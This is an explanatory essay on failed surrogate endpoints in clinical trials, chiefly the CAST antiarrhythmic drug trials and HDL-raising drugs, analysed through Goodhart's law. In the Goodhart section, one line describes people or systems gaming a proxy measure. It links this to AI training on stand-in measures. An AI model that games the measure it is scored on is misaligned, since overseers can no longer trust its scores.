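# Failed surrogate endpoints in medicine: invalid proxies or causal Goodhart?

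## What a surrogate endpoint is and what its failure leaves open

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the result patients want from a treatment. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and the size of a tumour on a scan can stand in for years of life. Medicine relies heavily on such substitutes, and some have worked well. Others have failed badly, because a drug improved the measurement but the patients who took it lived no longer than those who didn't, or died sooner. Two failures that researchers have studied in particular detail involved drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack and drugs that raised HDL ("good") cholesterol. Developers of artificial intelligence face a related problem, since they often train a system to score well on a measure that only stands in for what they want.

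### Markers and the outcomes they replace

The true outcome is whatever a treatment exists to improve. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines it by how a person feels, functions or survives. A marker, or biomarker, is a measurable quantity that correlates with the true outcome but is not part of it, such as cholesterol level, which people cannot feel. A marker becomes a surrogate endpoint when trialists use it to judge whether a treatment works.

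Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful surrogate endpoint. Ellenberg (1993) pointed out in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering it gives a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had amply shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes. Makers of new blood pressure drugs therefore had to show only that their drugs lowered blood pressure.

Surrogate endpoints are attractive mainly because they can make trials smaller and shorter. Suppose that 5 in 100 patients on standard care die during a trial and that a new drug would reduce that to 4. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the conventional 5 per cent threshold for a false alarm, researchers need about 6,700 patients in each group and may have to follow them for years. If the same drug also shifts a blood marker by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ),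 they need only about 63 patients in each group to detect the shift, and may have the answer in weeks. Each extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025).

Estimates of the share of trials that use a surrogate as the main measure of success range from 20 to 78 per cent, depending on the disease and the definition, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024). The paper also notes that the small, short trials that surrogates make possible yield little information about harm. With 63 patients in each group, a drug could double a 2 per cent death rate without the trial detecting it.

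The FDA grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A "validated" surrogate has strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" one has a good biological or epidemiological rationale but not enough clinical data, and a "candidate" is still under evaluation. Moving up a grade can be slow. The Institute for Progress describes an effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials that began in 2013 and succeeded in December 2025, although decades of trials had already collected the measurements. The FDA's public table of surrogates that have supported or could support approval has more than 200 entries, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticizes it for not showing how strong the evidence for each one is.

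### How to read a trial result

In a randomized trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the treatment. One group takes the drug, and the other takes a placebo (an inert look-alike) or continues with the usual care. Because the groups are formed by chance, they should be alike on average in age, smoking, severity of disease and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If more people then die in one group, the cause is either the treatment or luck, and statisticians can work out how large a difference luck alone is likely to produce. Medical records from ordinary practice describe people who were not sorted by chance, so those with high HDL cholesterol may differ from those with low HDL cholesterol in many other ways that affect their hearts.

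Most of the results are reported as one of two ratios. The first, relative risk, is the share of the treated group who had the event divided by the share of the comparison group who had it. If 40 of 1,000 treated patients die and 50 of 1,000 on placebo do, the relative risk is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, a 20 per cent reduction, though only one fewer death per hundred patients. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means the treated patients did worse.

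Unlike the relative risk, the hazard ratio takes account of time. A hazard is the rate at which people who are still alive die at a given moment, and the hazard ratio divides the treated group's rate by the comparison group's. At a hazard ratio of 1.5, surviving patients on the drug are dying at 1.5 times the rate of surviving patients on placebo. In a trial long enough for nearly everyone to die, the relative risk of death approaches 1 even if the drug added years of life, but the hazard ratio still reflects the delay. Trialists usually give either figure with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. When that range includes 1, the drug may have made no difference.

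### Predicting who will die, and standing in for survival

Doctors use markers to identify patients who are likely to do badly and to judge whether a treatment helps, and a marker can be good for one purpose and useless for the other. Prognosis is easier because the marker only has to correlate with the outcome. Using a marker as a surrogate for benefit is harder because a drug's improvement of the marker must show that the drug has improved the patient's chances. Statisticians summarize the difference as "a correlate does not a surrogate make." According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022), candidate surrogates usually predict individual patients' outcomes but less often predict how treatments affect those outcomes.

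Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, give an example from HIV. Pregnant women with low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. But a large amount of virus in the mother's blood causes both the low count and the higher risk. An injection that raised her CD4 count late in pregnancy would not reduce the amount of virus, so it would not make the baby safer.

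A marker can be an unsafe substitute for the outcome even when the two remain correlated under treatment. The same paper describes a trial in 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease, all of whom took a drug that raises hematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells occupy. One group took a standard dose and the other a high dose. Across both groups, the risk of death was roughly 30 per cent lower for each additional 10 points of hematocrit. The high dose raised hematocrit, but the rate of death or heart attack was 30 per cent higher in the high-dose group. Both findings can be true if, for example, sturdier patients reach a higher hematocrit on any dose while the extra drug does separate damage. Fleming and Powers attribute the harm partly to blood clots.

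### Extra heartbeats and HDL cholesterol

A ventricular premature beat is an early contraction of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, that starts in the ventricular muscle instead of the heart's natural pacemaker. Many people don't feel these beats, and doctors count them on an electrocardiogram, typically from a recorder that the patient wears for a day. Healthy people have them too, usually without harm. They are more worrying after a heart attack, because scarred muscle conducts electricity unevenly and a badly timed beat can trigger fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering of the ventricles that stops the circulation and kills within minutes. Heart attack survivors with frequent premature beats also died more often than survivors with few. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the beats would prevent some of these deaths. According to Fleming and Powers, more than a quarter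 of a million Americans a year took the drugs encainide and flecainide for this reason, until a placebo-controlled trial showed that the drugs raised the death rate.

HDL cholesterol was at least as plausible a surrogate. Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels inside particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry it into the walls of arteries, where it builds up the deposits behind most heart attacks. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles can collect cholesterol from cells, including cells in those deposits, and return it to the liver. "HDL cholesterol" on a laboratory report is the amount of cholesterol inside the HDL particles in a given volume of blood. People with more of it had fewer heart attacks. Large trials had already shown that statins, which lower LDL cholesterol, were effective, and raising HDL cholesterol looked like the obvious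 next step. The drugs that raised it had disappointing results, and one increased deaths.

Both targets were reasonable choices, because each correlated with the true outcome and doctors had a plausible mechanism to explain the correlation. Many proxies outside medicine have less support than that.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is any measure that stands in for a goal. The best-known warning about proxies comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control events. Most people know Goodhart's law from a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim 2020).

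Neither sentence explains why the pattern collapses. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, proposed four mechanisms, with AI systems partly in mind:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise.
- Extremal: the correlation came from ordinary cases and breaks down at extreme values of the proxy.
- Causal: the correlation is not causal, so pushing the proxy up does not push the goal up with it.
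- Adversarial: people or systems with other aims learn what the proxy is and game it.

The adversarial form requires someone with their own aims, so it has little bearing on the biology of heartbeats and lipoproteins. The causal form seems to fit failed surrogates best, although *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later defined it more narrowly.

All four mechanisms require a proxy that was once useful. An invalid proxy is a measure that did not track the intended goal even before anyone optimized it. Manheim's examples include total fat intake as a measure of a healthy diet. It is easy to understand, but it counts harmful trans fats together with polyunsaturated fats, which seem to be beneficial.

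Causal Goodhart depends on the difference between selection and intervention. Selection means picking out cases that already have a high value of the proxy, as a life insurer does by offering cheaper policies to people with high HDL cholesterol. Intervention means acting to change the value, as a doctor does by prescribing a drug to raise HDL. In Manheim's example, students who sit near the front of a classroom tend to get better grades. A teacher who needs a quiz team in a hurry could reasonably pick the front row, because selection requires only the correlation. If the teacher instead moves the weakest students to the front, the correlation will probably vanish, because keen students choose those seats and the seats do not make students keen. By Garrabrant's test, causal Goodhart goes away if one only samples cases with a high proxy value and does not cause the value to be high.

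### Three readings of a failed surrogate

When a drug improves a marker but patients gain nothing, or die, the result alone is compatible with at least three explanations.

1. The marker was never a valid target. What doctors measured did not track the disease process they cared about, even in patients whom nobody had treated. The amount of cholesterol inside HDL particles, for example, might be a poor guide to how much cholesterol the particles clear from arteries. The remedy is to measure something else, and a more powerful drug for shifting the old number would be a waste of effort.

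2. The link held until someone intervened. The marker did predict deaths in untreated patients, but only because some common cause lay behind both, or because the disease itself altered the marker. The drug changed the marker and left the cause alone. Doctors can then go on using the marker to judge who is at risk, while drug developers should stop aiming at it unless they find evidence that changing it changes survival.

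3. The marker was sound and the drug did harm by another route. Improving the marker helped, or would have, but the drug also had an off-target effect, meaning an effect on the true outcome that does not pass through the marker, and this cancelled or outweighed the benefit. Here the target can stay. What has to change is the drug, and the trials of its successors must be large and long enough to catch a harm that the marker cannot register.

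These accounts are less separate than a numbered list makes them look. If a marker has no causal influence on survival, changing it should not affect survival. Extra deaths therefore point to some other action of the drug, but they do not show that the marker was sound, since a drug can have a harmful side effect and also target a marker that has no influence on survival. A result of no change in survival is no easier to interpret, because it may mean that the marker had no causal influence or that a real benefit and a real harm balanced. The word "valid" is also confusing, because Manheim holds that a metric with no causal relationship to the goal is invalid, and by that standard a marker that accurately predicted deaths for decades could still count as invalid from the start.

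The choice of reading affects which drugs are worth testing. A company might have a second HDL-raising drug in development, chemically unlike one that has just failed. If the failed drug killed people through a side effect unique to it, the new drug is worth testing in a large trial. If HDL cholesterol is correlated with heart disease but has no effect on it, several thousand patients would spend years taking a drug that could not help them, and some might come to harm from it.

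## What patient records showed before anyone changed the markers

Cohort studies found that extra heartbeats and HDL cholesterol both predicted survival in patients who had not been treated for them, though with more exceptions for HDL cholesterol. In these studies, researchers measure a group of people, leave them to their ordinary care and count who later falls ill or dies. The results suggest that neither marker was an invalid proxy from the start.

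### Extra heartbeats and damaged hearts

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the heart-slowing drug propranolol, collected 24-hour recordings from 3,290 people who had survived a heart attack. For *Prognostic significance of ventricular ectopic activity in survivors of acute myocardial infarction* (1987), Kostis and colleagues studied the 1,640 patients on placebo, of whom 163 died over about two years. The researchers tried seven definitions of a worrying recording. By every one of them, patients who met the definition had 2.3 to 2.7 times the odds of dying. (Odds are deaths divided by survivors, and when deaths are uncommon an odds ratio is close to a relative risk.)

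The obvious rival explanation is heart damage. A heart attack that destroys a lot of muscle leaves a large scar, which causes extra beats. It also weakens the heart's pumping, which can kill the patient whether or not the extra beats do any harm. Consistent with this, Kostis and colleagues found more extra beats in patients with heart failure or an earlier heart attack.

To separate the risk linked to extra heartbeats from the risk linked to weak pumping, researchers compare patients whose hearts pump about equally well. The usual measure is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pushes out, which is normally more than half. Bigger's *Do ventricular arrhythmias and left ventricular dysfunction predict mortality in patients after myocardial infarction?* analysed 766 patients from nine hospitals. Patients with an ejection fraction below 30 per cent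 had 3.5 times the hazard of death, and those with three or more extra beats an hour had 2.0 times the hazard, each after adjustment for the other. Kostis and colleagues adjusted for 16 other prognostic factors, and extra beats still predicted death. In their low-risk group, which had no earlier heart attack, no enlarged heart and no ST depression (a sign on the electrocardiogram that often means poor blood supply), 9.1 per cent of patients with extra beats died, against 2.4 per cent of those without.

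Adjustment did weaken the link between extra heartbeats and death. *Prevalence and prognostic significance of ventricular arrhythmias after acute myocardial infarction* (1993) covers 8,676 patients who had received clot-dissolving drugs. Within six months, 5.5 per cent of those with more than 10 extra beats an hour had died, against 2.0 per cent of those with hardly any. The unadjusted ratio was 2.75, and after adjustment the relative risk was 1.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.26). Nobody can tell from such figures whether a perfect measure of heart damage would have removed the rest of the link. Two patients with the same ejection fraction can have scars of different sizes in different places, and the extra beats may reflect that difference.

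The cohorts also differ on which patients' extra beats were dangerous. *Risk factors for sudden death after acute myocardial infarction* (Mukharji, Rude and colleagues, 1984) reported that 18 per cent of patients with both frequent extra beats and a weak left ventricle died suddenly, 11 times the share among patients with neither. In a European cohort of 378 patients, Andresen, Bethge and colleagues (1990) found two-year mortality of 4.0 per cent among those whose only problem was paired or repeated extra beats, compared with 6.9 per cent for the whole cohort. The danger was presumably greatest for patients who also had a weak heart. But these samples are small, and in the larger sample studied by Kostis and colleagues, extra beats were associated with the highest relative risk in the patients with the least damage.

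Some evidence favours a causal role for extra heartbeats. Ruberman and colleagues followed men for five years after a heart attack. Those with runs of extra beats, or with beats that fell at a vulnerable point in the heart's cycle, had a 25 per cent rate of sudden coronary death, against 6 per cent for men with no extra beats. After adjustment, complex extra beats were the strongest predictor of sudden death, while heart failure was the strongest predictor of other cardiac deaths. This is roughly what one would expect if the beats set off fatal fibrillation. But men with complex extra beats also died more often of other cardiac causes (15 per cent against 7 per cent), so the beats were not linked only to sudden death.

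Propranolol reduced deaths after a heart attack. If it did so by suppressing extra heartbeats, patients with many of them should have benefited most. Friedman, Byington and colleagues (1986), in *Effect of propranolol in patients with myocardial infarction and ventricular arrhythmia*, found that the drug lowered sudden deaths by 28 per cent among patients with complex arrhythmias and by 16 per cent among those without arrhythmias, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that the drug probably did not work through heart rhythm alone.

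### Patients who improved on placebo

Doctors who prescribed a drug for extra heartbeats usually judged it by whether the count fell. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study in the 1980s showed that this judgement was unreliable in a single patient. It enrolled 502 heart attack survivors, nearly all with at least 10 extra beats an hour, and randomly assigned them to one of four drugs or placebo. *Recruitment and baseline description of patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study* (1988) defines success as at least 70 per cent fewer extra beats and over 90 per cent fewer runs of rapid beats. Three of the drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, clearly outperformed placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010).

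Many of the 100 placebo patients also seemed to respond. Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) reported in *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction* that 27 per cent reached the 70 per cent reduction in extra beats on the first follow-up recording. After six recordings, 48 per cent had reached it at least once.

Part of the explanation is regression to the mean, the statistical effect behind regressional Goodhart. Patients entered the study because a recording had shown a high count, and some of them had worn the recorder on an unusually bad day, so their next count was likely to be lower whatever treatment they received. Each further recording gave them another chance of an unusually good day. The counts also kept falling between the third month and the twelfth, so some of the improvement may have been real recovery.

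Patients' arrhythmia counts varied widely without any change in treatment. *Spontaneous variability of ventricular arrhythmias* reports that, with one day of recording before treatment and one day after it, a patient's count had to rise by 1,780 per cent before a doctor could confidently blame the drug. Pratt and colleagues found that within a year 19 per cent of the placebo patients died, developed heart failure or had a worse arrhythmia, all of which a doctor could have attributed to drug toxicity.

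### Why patients who respond to a drug live longer

Doctors also had reason to trust suppression because patients whose arrhythmia was controlled by a drug tended to live longer than patients whose arrhythmia was not. Before the main trial, Bigger (1987) gave two possible explanations for this in *Methodology for clinical trials with antiarrhythmic drugs to prevent cardiac death*. The tests might be identifying drugs that worked, or they might only be separating high-risk patients from low-risk ones while the drugs had no effect on survival.

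An invented example shows how the sorting works. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug that suppresses extra beats and does nothing else. Of the 600 with fairly strong hearts, 80 per cent respond and 5 per cent die, whether or not they respond. Of the 400 with weak hearts, 40 per cent respond and 15 per cent die, again regardless of response. In total, 48 of the 640 responders die (7.5 per cent), compared with 42 of the 360 non-responders (11.7 per cent). Responders have 0.64 times the non-responders' risk of death, although the same 90 people would have died without the drug.

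The design of the main trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), exposes this effect. Everyone first took one of the drugs without blinding. Patients whose abnormal beats it suppressed were then randomly assigned to stay on the drug or switch to placebo. The placebo group therefore consisted mainly of people who had responded to a drug and then stopped taking it.

*Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1991) compared 942 patients who were given a placebo with 318 who survived the trial's open phase but never entered the randomized part. About 70 per cent of the 318 were left out because the drugs had failed to suppress their abnormal heartbeats or had caused adverse effects. In the placebo group, 4 per cent died or were resuscitated after cardiac arrest, compared with 8.5 per cent of those left out. The patients left out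 were older and had weaker hearts, and when the researchers matched them with similar placebo patients, they found no significant difference.

*Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991), on baseline predictors of death, reported one-year mortality of 3.9 per cent among placebo patients in the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. In a companion paper with the same main title, Hallstrom, Bigger and colleagues estimated that mortality among everyone who enrolled would have been 6.3 to 8.4 per cent if the drugs had killed nobody, which is in line with other cohorts of heart attack survivors. Selecting people who responded to a drug had produced an unusually healthy group.

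Differences in heart damage explain at least some of this. *Relations between heart failure, ejection fraction, arrhythmia suppression and mortality* (Hallstrom, Pratt and colleagues, 1995) found that the drugs were less likely to suppress the beats in patients with heart failure or a low ejection fraction, and that these patients were more likely to die. *Relation of baseline characteristics to suppression of ventricular arrhythmias* (Anderson, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1989) had already found in the pilot study that patients with a higher ejection fraction were more likely to respond to the drugs. Patients with no earlier heart attack were more likely to "respond" to placebo.

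Across CAST and its successor, CAST-II, the 1,778 patients whose beats were easy to suppress had 0.59 times the risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest of the 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. Adjusting for heart failure, ejection fraction and other known differences moved that ratio only to 0.66, so those differences do not explain the whole gap. Ease of suppression may reflect something about the heart muscle that the other measurements miss. The lower risk cannot be evidence that suppression saved these patients, because more of them died on encainide and flecainide than on placebo, as *Preliminary report* (1989) had announced.

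Another analysis of CAST seems to undercut the original correlation. Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991) examined 1,498 patients in *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*. Among patients on encainide or flecainide, those with more extra beats at the start had a higher risk of death or cardiac arrest. The placebo group had no such trend. Taken at face value, this means the drugs made otherwise harmless beats dangerous.

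The data do not prove that conclusion, because the placebo group had only 26 deaths and cardiac arrests, too few to rule out a moderate trend. CAST also enrolled only people with at least six extra beats an hour, whereas the earlier cohorts compared patients with many extra beats to patients with few. The result therefore does not contradict the older correlation, but it suggests that the count may have been a poor predictor of who was in danger among the patients who would get the drugs.

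### HDL cholesterol and the other blood fats

HDL cholesterol's reputation as protective comes largely from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running cohort in Massachusetts. *High density lipoprotein as a protective factor against coronary heart disease* (1977) reports on about 2,500 people aged 49 to 82, of whom 142 developed coronary disease in four years. HDL cholesterol predicted the disease better than any other blood fat, and adjusting for the others did not weaken the result. *High density lipoprotein cholesterol and mortality* (1988) reports that after 12 years, men in the lowest fifth for HDL cholesterol had 4.1 times the risk of coronary death of men in the highest fifth. The corresponding ratio for women was 3.1.

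Triglycerides, the main form in which blood carries fat, were the most likely confounder, because people with high triglycerides tend to have low HDL cholesterol. *Major lipids, apolipoproteins, and risk of vascular disease* (2009) pooled 68 studies with 302,430 participants. Each year, 6.4 in every 1,000 people in the bottom third for HDL cholesterol developed coronary disease, compared with 2.4 in the top third. For triglycerides, the rates were 2.6 in the bottom third and 6.2 in the top third. After adjustment for the other fats and conventional risk factors, triglycerides were no longer associated with coronary disease (hazard ratio 0.99), but HDL cholesterol still was, with a hazard ratio of 0.78 for each additional 15 mg/dL.

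The association between HDL and risk remained, but it was weaker. If HDL levels follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom thirds differ by about 2.2 standard deviations. A hazard ratio of 0.78 per standard deviation then implies a 1.7-fold difference in risk between the two groups, compared with 2.7-fold in the raw data.

Other cohorts showed a weaker link between HDL cholesterol and heart disease. Mackey and colleagues followed 5,598 people and measured both their lipoprotein particle counts and the cholesterol inside the particles. Adjusting for the particle counts substantially weakened the link with HDL cholesterol, but a higher number of HDL particles still predicted less heart disease. In a US cohort of 23,901, HDL cholesterol had no significant link to coronary disease after full adjustment, Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported. Low levels predicted risk in white but not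 Black participants, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

The link also changes at very high HDL cholesterol levels. The Canadian CANHEART study, *High-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol and Cause-Specific Mortality in Individuals Without Previous Cardiovascular Conditions* (2016), covered 631,762 people in Ontario, and the review *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* gives its hazard ratios. *Sex-Specific Relationships between HDL-Cholesterol Levels and 10-Year Mortality* covers 1.7 million South Koreans who already had vascular disease, and *Association between extremely high-density lipoprotein cholesterol and adverse cardiovascular outcomes* pools earlier studies. The two studies and the pooled analysis all compare people with very high levels to people nearer the middle.

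| Population | Deaths counted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, above 90 mg/dL | Non-cardiovascular | 1.72 | 1.32 |
| South Korea, above 90 mg/dL | All causes | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Pooled studies, "extremely high" | All causes | 1.21 | 1.04 (not significant) |

Very high HDL cholesterol may not be what harms these people. Heavy drinking, for example, raises HDL, although the Korean researchers still found excess deaths after adjusting for alcohol. *Is a High HDL-Cholesterol Level Always Beneficial?* reports that in six pooled American cohorts, the excess deaths among men with very high levels shrank after adjustment for ordinary risk factors.

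The low end of the CANHEART data fits the idea that HDL protects arteries just as poorly. Men with HDL cholesterol at or below 30 mg/dL had 1.81 times the cardiovascular mortality of men with mid-range levels, but also 1.61 times the cancer mortality. Clearing cholesterol from arteries should not prevent cancer. HealthDay reported that people with low HDL cholesterol also had lower incomes and smoked more. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but the cancer result still suggests that low HDL cholesterol is partly a sign of poor general health.

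### Whether the markers tracked the outcome

Extra heartbeats predicted death among heart attack survivors before doctors began suppressing the beats, and part of the link remained after every adjustment researchers tried. The strict invalid-proxy explanation therefore does not fit them. HDL cholesterol also predicted heart disease across the range of levels most people have. The case for calling it invalid is somewhat stronger, because particle counts seem to provide much of the same information and the link reverses at the highest levels, but HDL would still have improved a doctor's estimate of a typical patient's risk.

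Neither finding shows what would happen if a treatment changed the marker. Survivors with frequent extra beats will have a higher death rate whether the beats trigger fibrillation or scar tissue causes both separately, and researchers can use statistical adjustment to distinguish these cases only if they have measured the scar well. Similarly, if a drug raises a person's HDL cholesterol from 40 to 80 mg/dL, that person may still have the diet, income and triglycerides associated with a level of 40.

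Even researchers with very large cohorts have had to look beyond them to tell whether a marker affects health. Madsen and colleagues followed more than 116,000 people in Copenhagen for *Extreme high high-density lipoprotein cholesterol is paradoxically associated with high mortality* (2017). Healio (2017) quotes their view that the link between HDL cholesterol and better health does not appear to be causal. They cited randomized trials in which drugs that raised HDL cholesterol had failed.

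## Trials of drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

CAST tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats would help heart attack survivors live longer. Two of its drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats and more than doubled the death rate. The trial showed that doctors should not give these drugs to such patients, but it did not show whether having fewer extra beats is helpful, harmful or irrelevant, because the drugs also affected the heart in other ways.

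### Testing suppression in patients who had already responded

In the mid-1980s, beta-blockers (drugs such as propranolol, which dampen the effect of adrenaline on the heart) were the only antiarrhythmic drugs known to reduce deaths after a heart attack. They have many other effects, so the benefit may not have come from the change in rhythm. Trials of other antiarrhythmic drugs had found no significant benefit. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's official record, gives possible explanations. Most of the earlier trials were small and did not select patients with frequent extra beats, and some may have used the wrong drugs or doses. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up CAST partly to avoid these problems. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients.

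The patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier. Their average age was 61 and their average ejection fraction 40 per cent, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The extra beats caused them few or no symptoms, so preventing death was the only good reason to treat them.

By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the trial's open phase, and 1,727 of them (75 per cent) had responded to a drug and gone on to the randomized comparison with placebo.

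This design made CAST an unusually clean test of whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths. The drugs had already reduced extra heartbeats in everyone who was randomized, so if patients did no better, it would be hard to argue that the drugs had changed the marker too little or in too few people. If suppression prevents deaths, the patients who stayed on a drug should have outlived those who stopped. The design also favoured the drugs, because patients who died or reacted badly during the open phase were excluded from the comparison.

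The test was still imperfect because counts of extra beats often fall without treatment, as they did in the pilot study's placebo group. The two groups' counts therefore probably differed by less than the design suggests. More fundamentally, the investigators could randomize only the drug, so they could not suppress one group's extra beats without also affecting the heart in other ways.

### One extra death for every 21 patients

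The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989, after an average follow-up of ten months. According to their *Preliminary report*, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

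In the final count, 8.3 per cent of the treated patients died, compared with 3.5 per cent of the placebo patients. This difference of 4.8 percentage points means the drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 people who took them for ten months. Allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be between one in 14 and one in 40.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
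|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the excess deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. Other cardiac deaths were also more common on the drugs, mainly because of new heart attacks with shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly to maintain circulation (11 on the drugs, 3 on placebo).

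Nonlethal events (fainting, angina, heart failure, new heart attacks and dangerous but survivable fast rhythms) were about as common on placebo as on the drugs. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* interprets this to mean that both groups had similar rates of arrhythmia and ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), but patients on the drugs were more likely to die from them. A doctor who followed a few patients would therefore have seen fewer extra beats and no obvious increase in warning signs. Without the placebo group, the deaths would have looked like ordinary deaths from heart disease.

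### Moricizine

The third drug, moricizine, had not shown the same excess of deaths, so the investigators continued with it alone in CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the protocol to enrol patients at greater risk. Participants had to be within 90 days of their heart attack and have an ejection fraction of 40 per cent or less. The investigators also accepted patients with more serious arrhythmias and allowed a higher dose of the drug.

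The second trial also had a comparison group for the first two weeks of treatment. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who took a placebo or nothing. That is one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 48 patients treated. The first CAST could not have detected this kind of harm because everyone in its open phase was taking a drug.

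Patients who got through the first two weeks and entered long-term treatment did no better on moricizine than on placebo. There were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on the drug and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators stopped the trial early because of the deaths in the first two weeks and because they estimated that it had less than an 8 per cent chance of showing a survival benefit.

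### The lorcainide deaths that nobody acted on

An earlier trial had produced a similar warning. In 1980, researchers in Nottingham began testing lorcainide, a drug in the same class as encainide and flecainide, in 95 people with suspected heart attacks. John Hampton, one of the researchers, reported in a 2015 account for the James Lind Library that patients on lorcainide had fewer serious arrhythmias, but 9 of the 48 died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo.

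The researchers assumed the difference was due to chance. They had planned the trial to measure arrhythmias and had not named death as an outcome. The overall death rate of about 10 per cent was what they expected, and they saw no pattern in the causes of death. Several journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results did not appear until 1993. Hampton thinks in retrospect that the drug probably did cause the deaths, although he says nobody can be sure.

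The trial may also have overstated how much lorcainide reduced arrhythmias. Hirji and Fagerland (2009), in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, point out that the researchers could record arrhythmias only in patients who were still alive and in the study. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 remaining lorcainide patients had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of the 34 remaining placebo patients. Hirji and Fagerland use invented data to show that a drug can produce such a gap just by killing the patients with the worst arrhythmias, because the survivors have healthier recordings. Counting each death in the lorcainide trial as a severe arrhythmia, which is a harsh assumption, changes the figures to 11 of 33 on the drug and 14 of 35 on placebo and removes most of the apparent benefit.

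### How a drug could suppress extra beats and cause fibrillation

The CAST investigators wrote in 1991 that they did not know why encainide and flecainide killed people. The leading explanation since then has been that the drugs slow the electrical impulse that makes the heart contract. The impulse travels as sodium flows into one muscle cell after another, and these drugs block the channels that let sodium in. This presumably makes it harder for a stray impulse to start an extra beat, but in a damaged heart it can also help an impulse travel in a circle.

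Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, explain that an impulse can keep travelling around such a circuit, which cardiologists call re-entry, only if its wavelength is shorter than the path. The wavelength is the impulse's speed multiplied by the time that activated muscle needs to recover before it can respond again. This is the length of muscle behind the impulse that cannot yet respond.

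Suppose an impulse travels at 50 centimetres a second around a scar, the path is 10 centimetres long and the muscle takes 0.25 seconds to recover. The wavelength, which is the distance the impulse travels while the muscle recovers, is 12.5 centimetres. This is longer than the path, so the impulse dies out when it reaches muscle that has not recovered. If a drug slows the impulse to 30 centimetres a second, the wavelength falls to 7.5 centimetres and the impulse can circle indefinitely. Flecainide also lengthens the recovery time, which increases the wavelength, but even with a recovery time of 0.3 seconds it would be only 9 centimetres, still shorter than the path. A rapid circuit like this can break up into fibrillation.

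Experiments in dogs support this explanation, particularly where the blood supply is poor. According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide caused arrhythmias in dogs with a freshly blocked artery at concentrations about 20 times lower than in dogs with a healed heart attack. The lower concentrations were within the range doctors aim for in patients. The dogs with a fresh blockage usually developed fibrillation, while those with healed damage had a more regular fast rhythm.

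Data from CAST patients suggest the same thing. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack, but by only 1.7 in those who had had a Q-wave attack. Non-Q-wave attacks usually damage only part of the thickness of the heart wall, which leaves more living muscle that can run short of blood. If scars were the main problem, one would expect the larger increase in risk after Q-wave attacks. But the comparison comes from a subgroup analysis of a trial with 89 deaths, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

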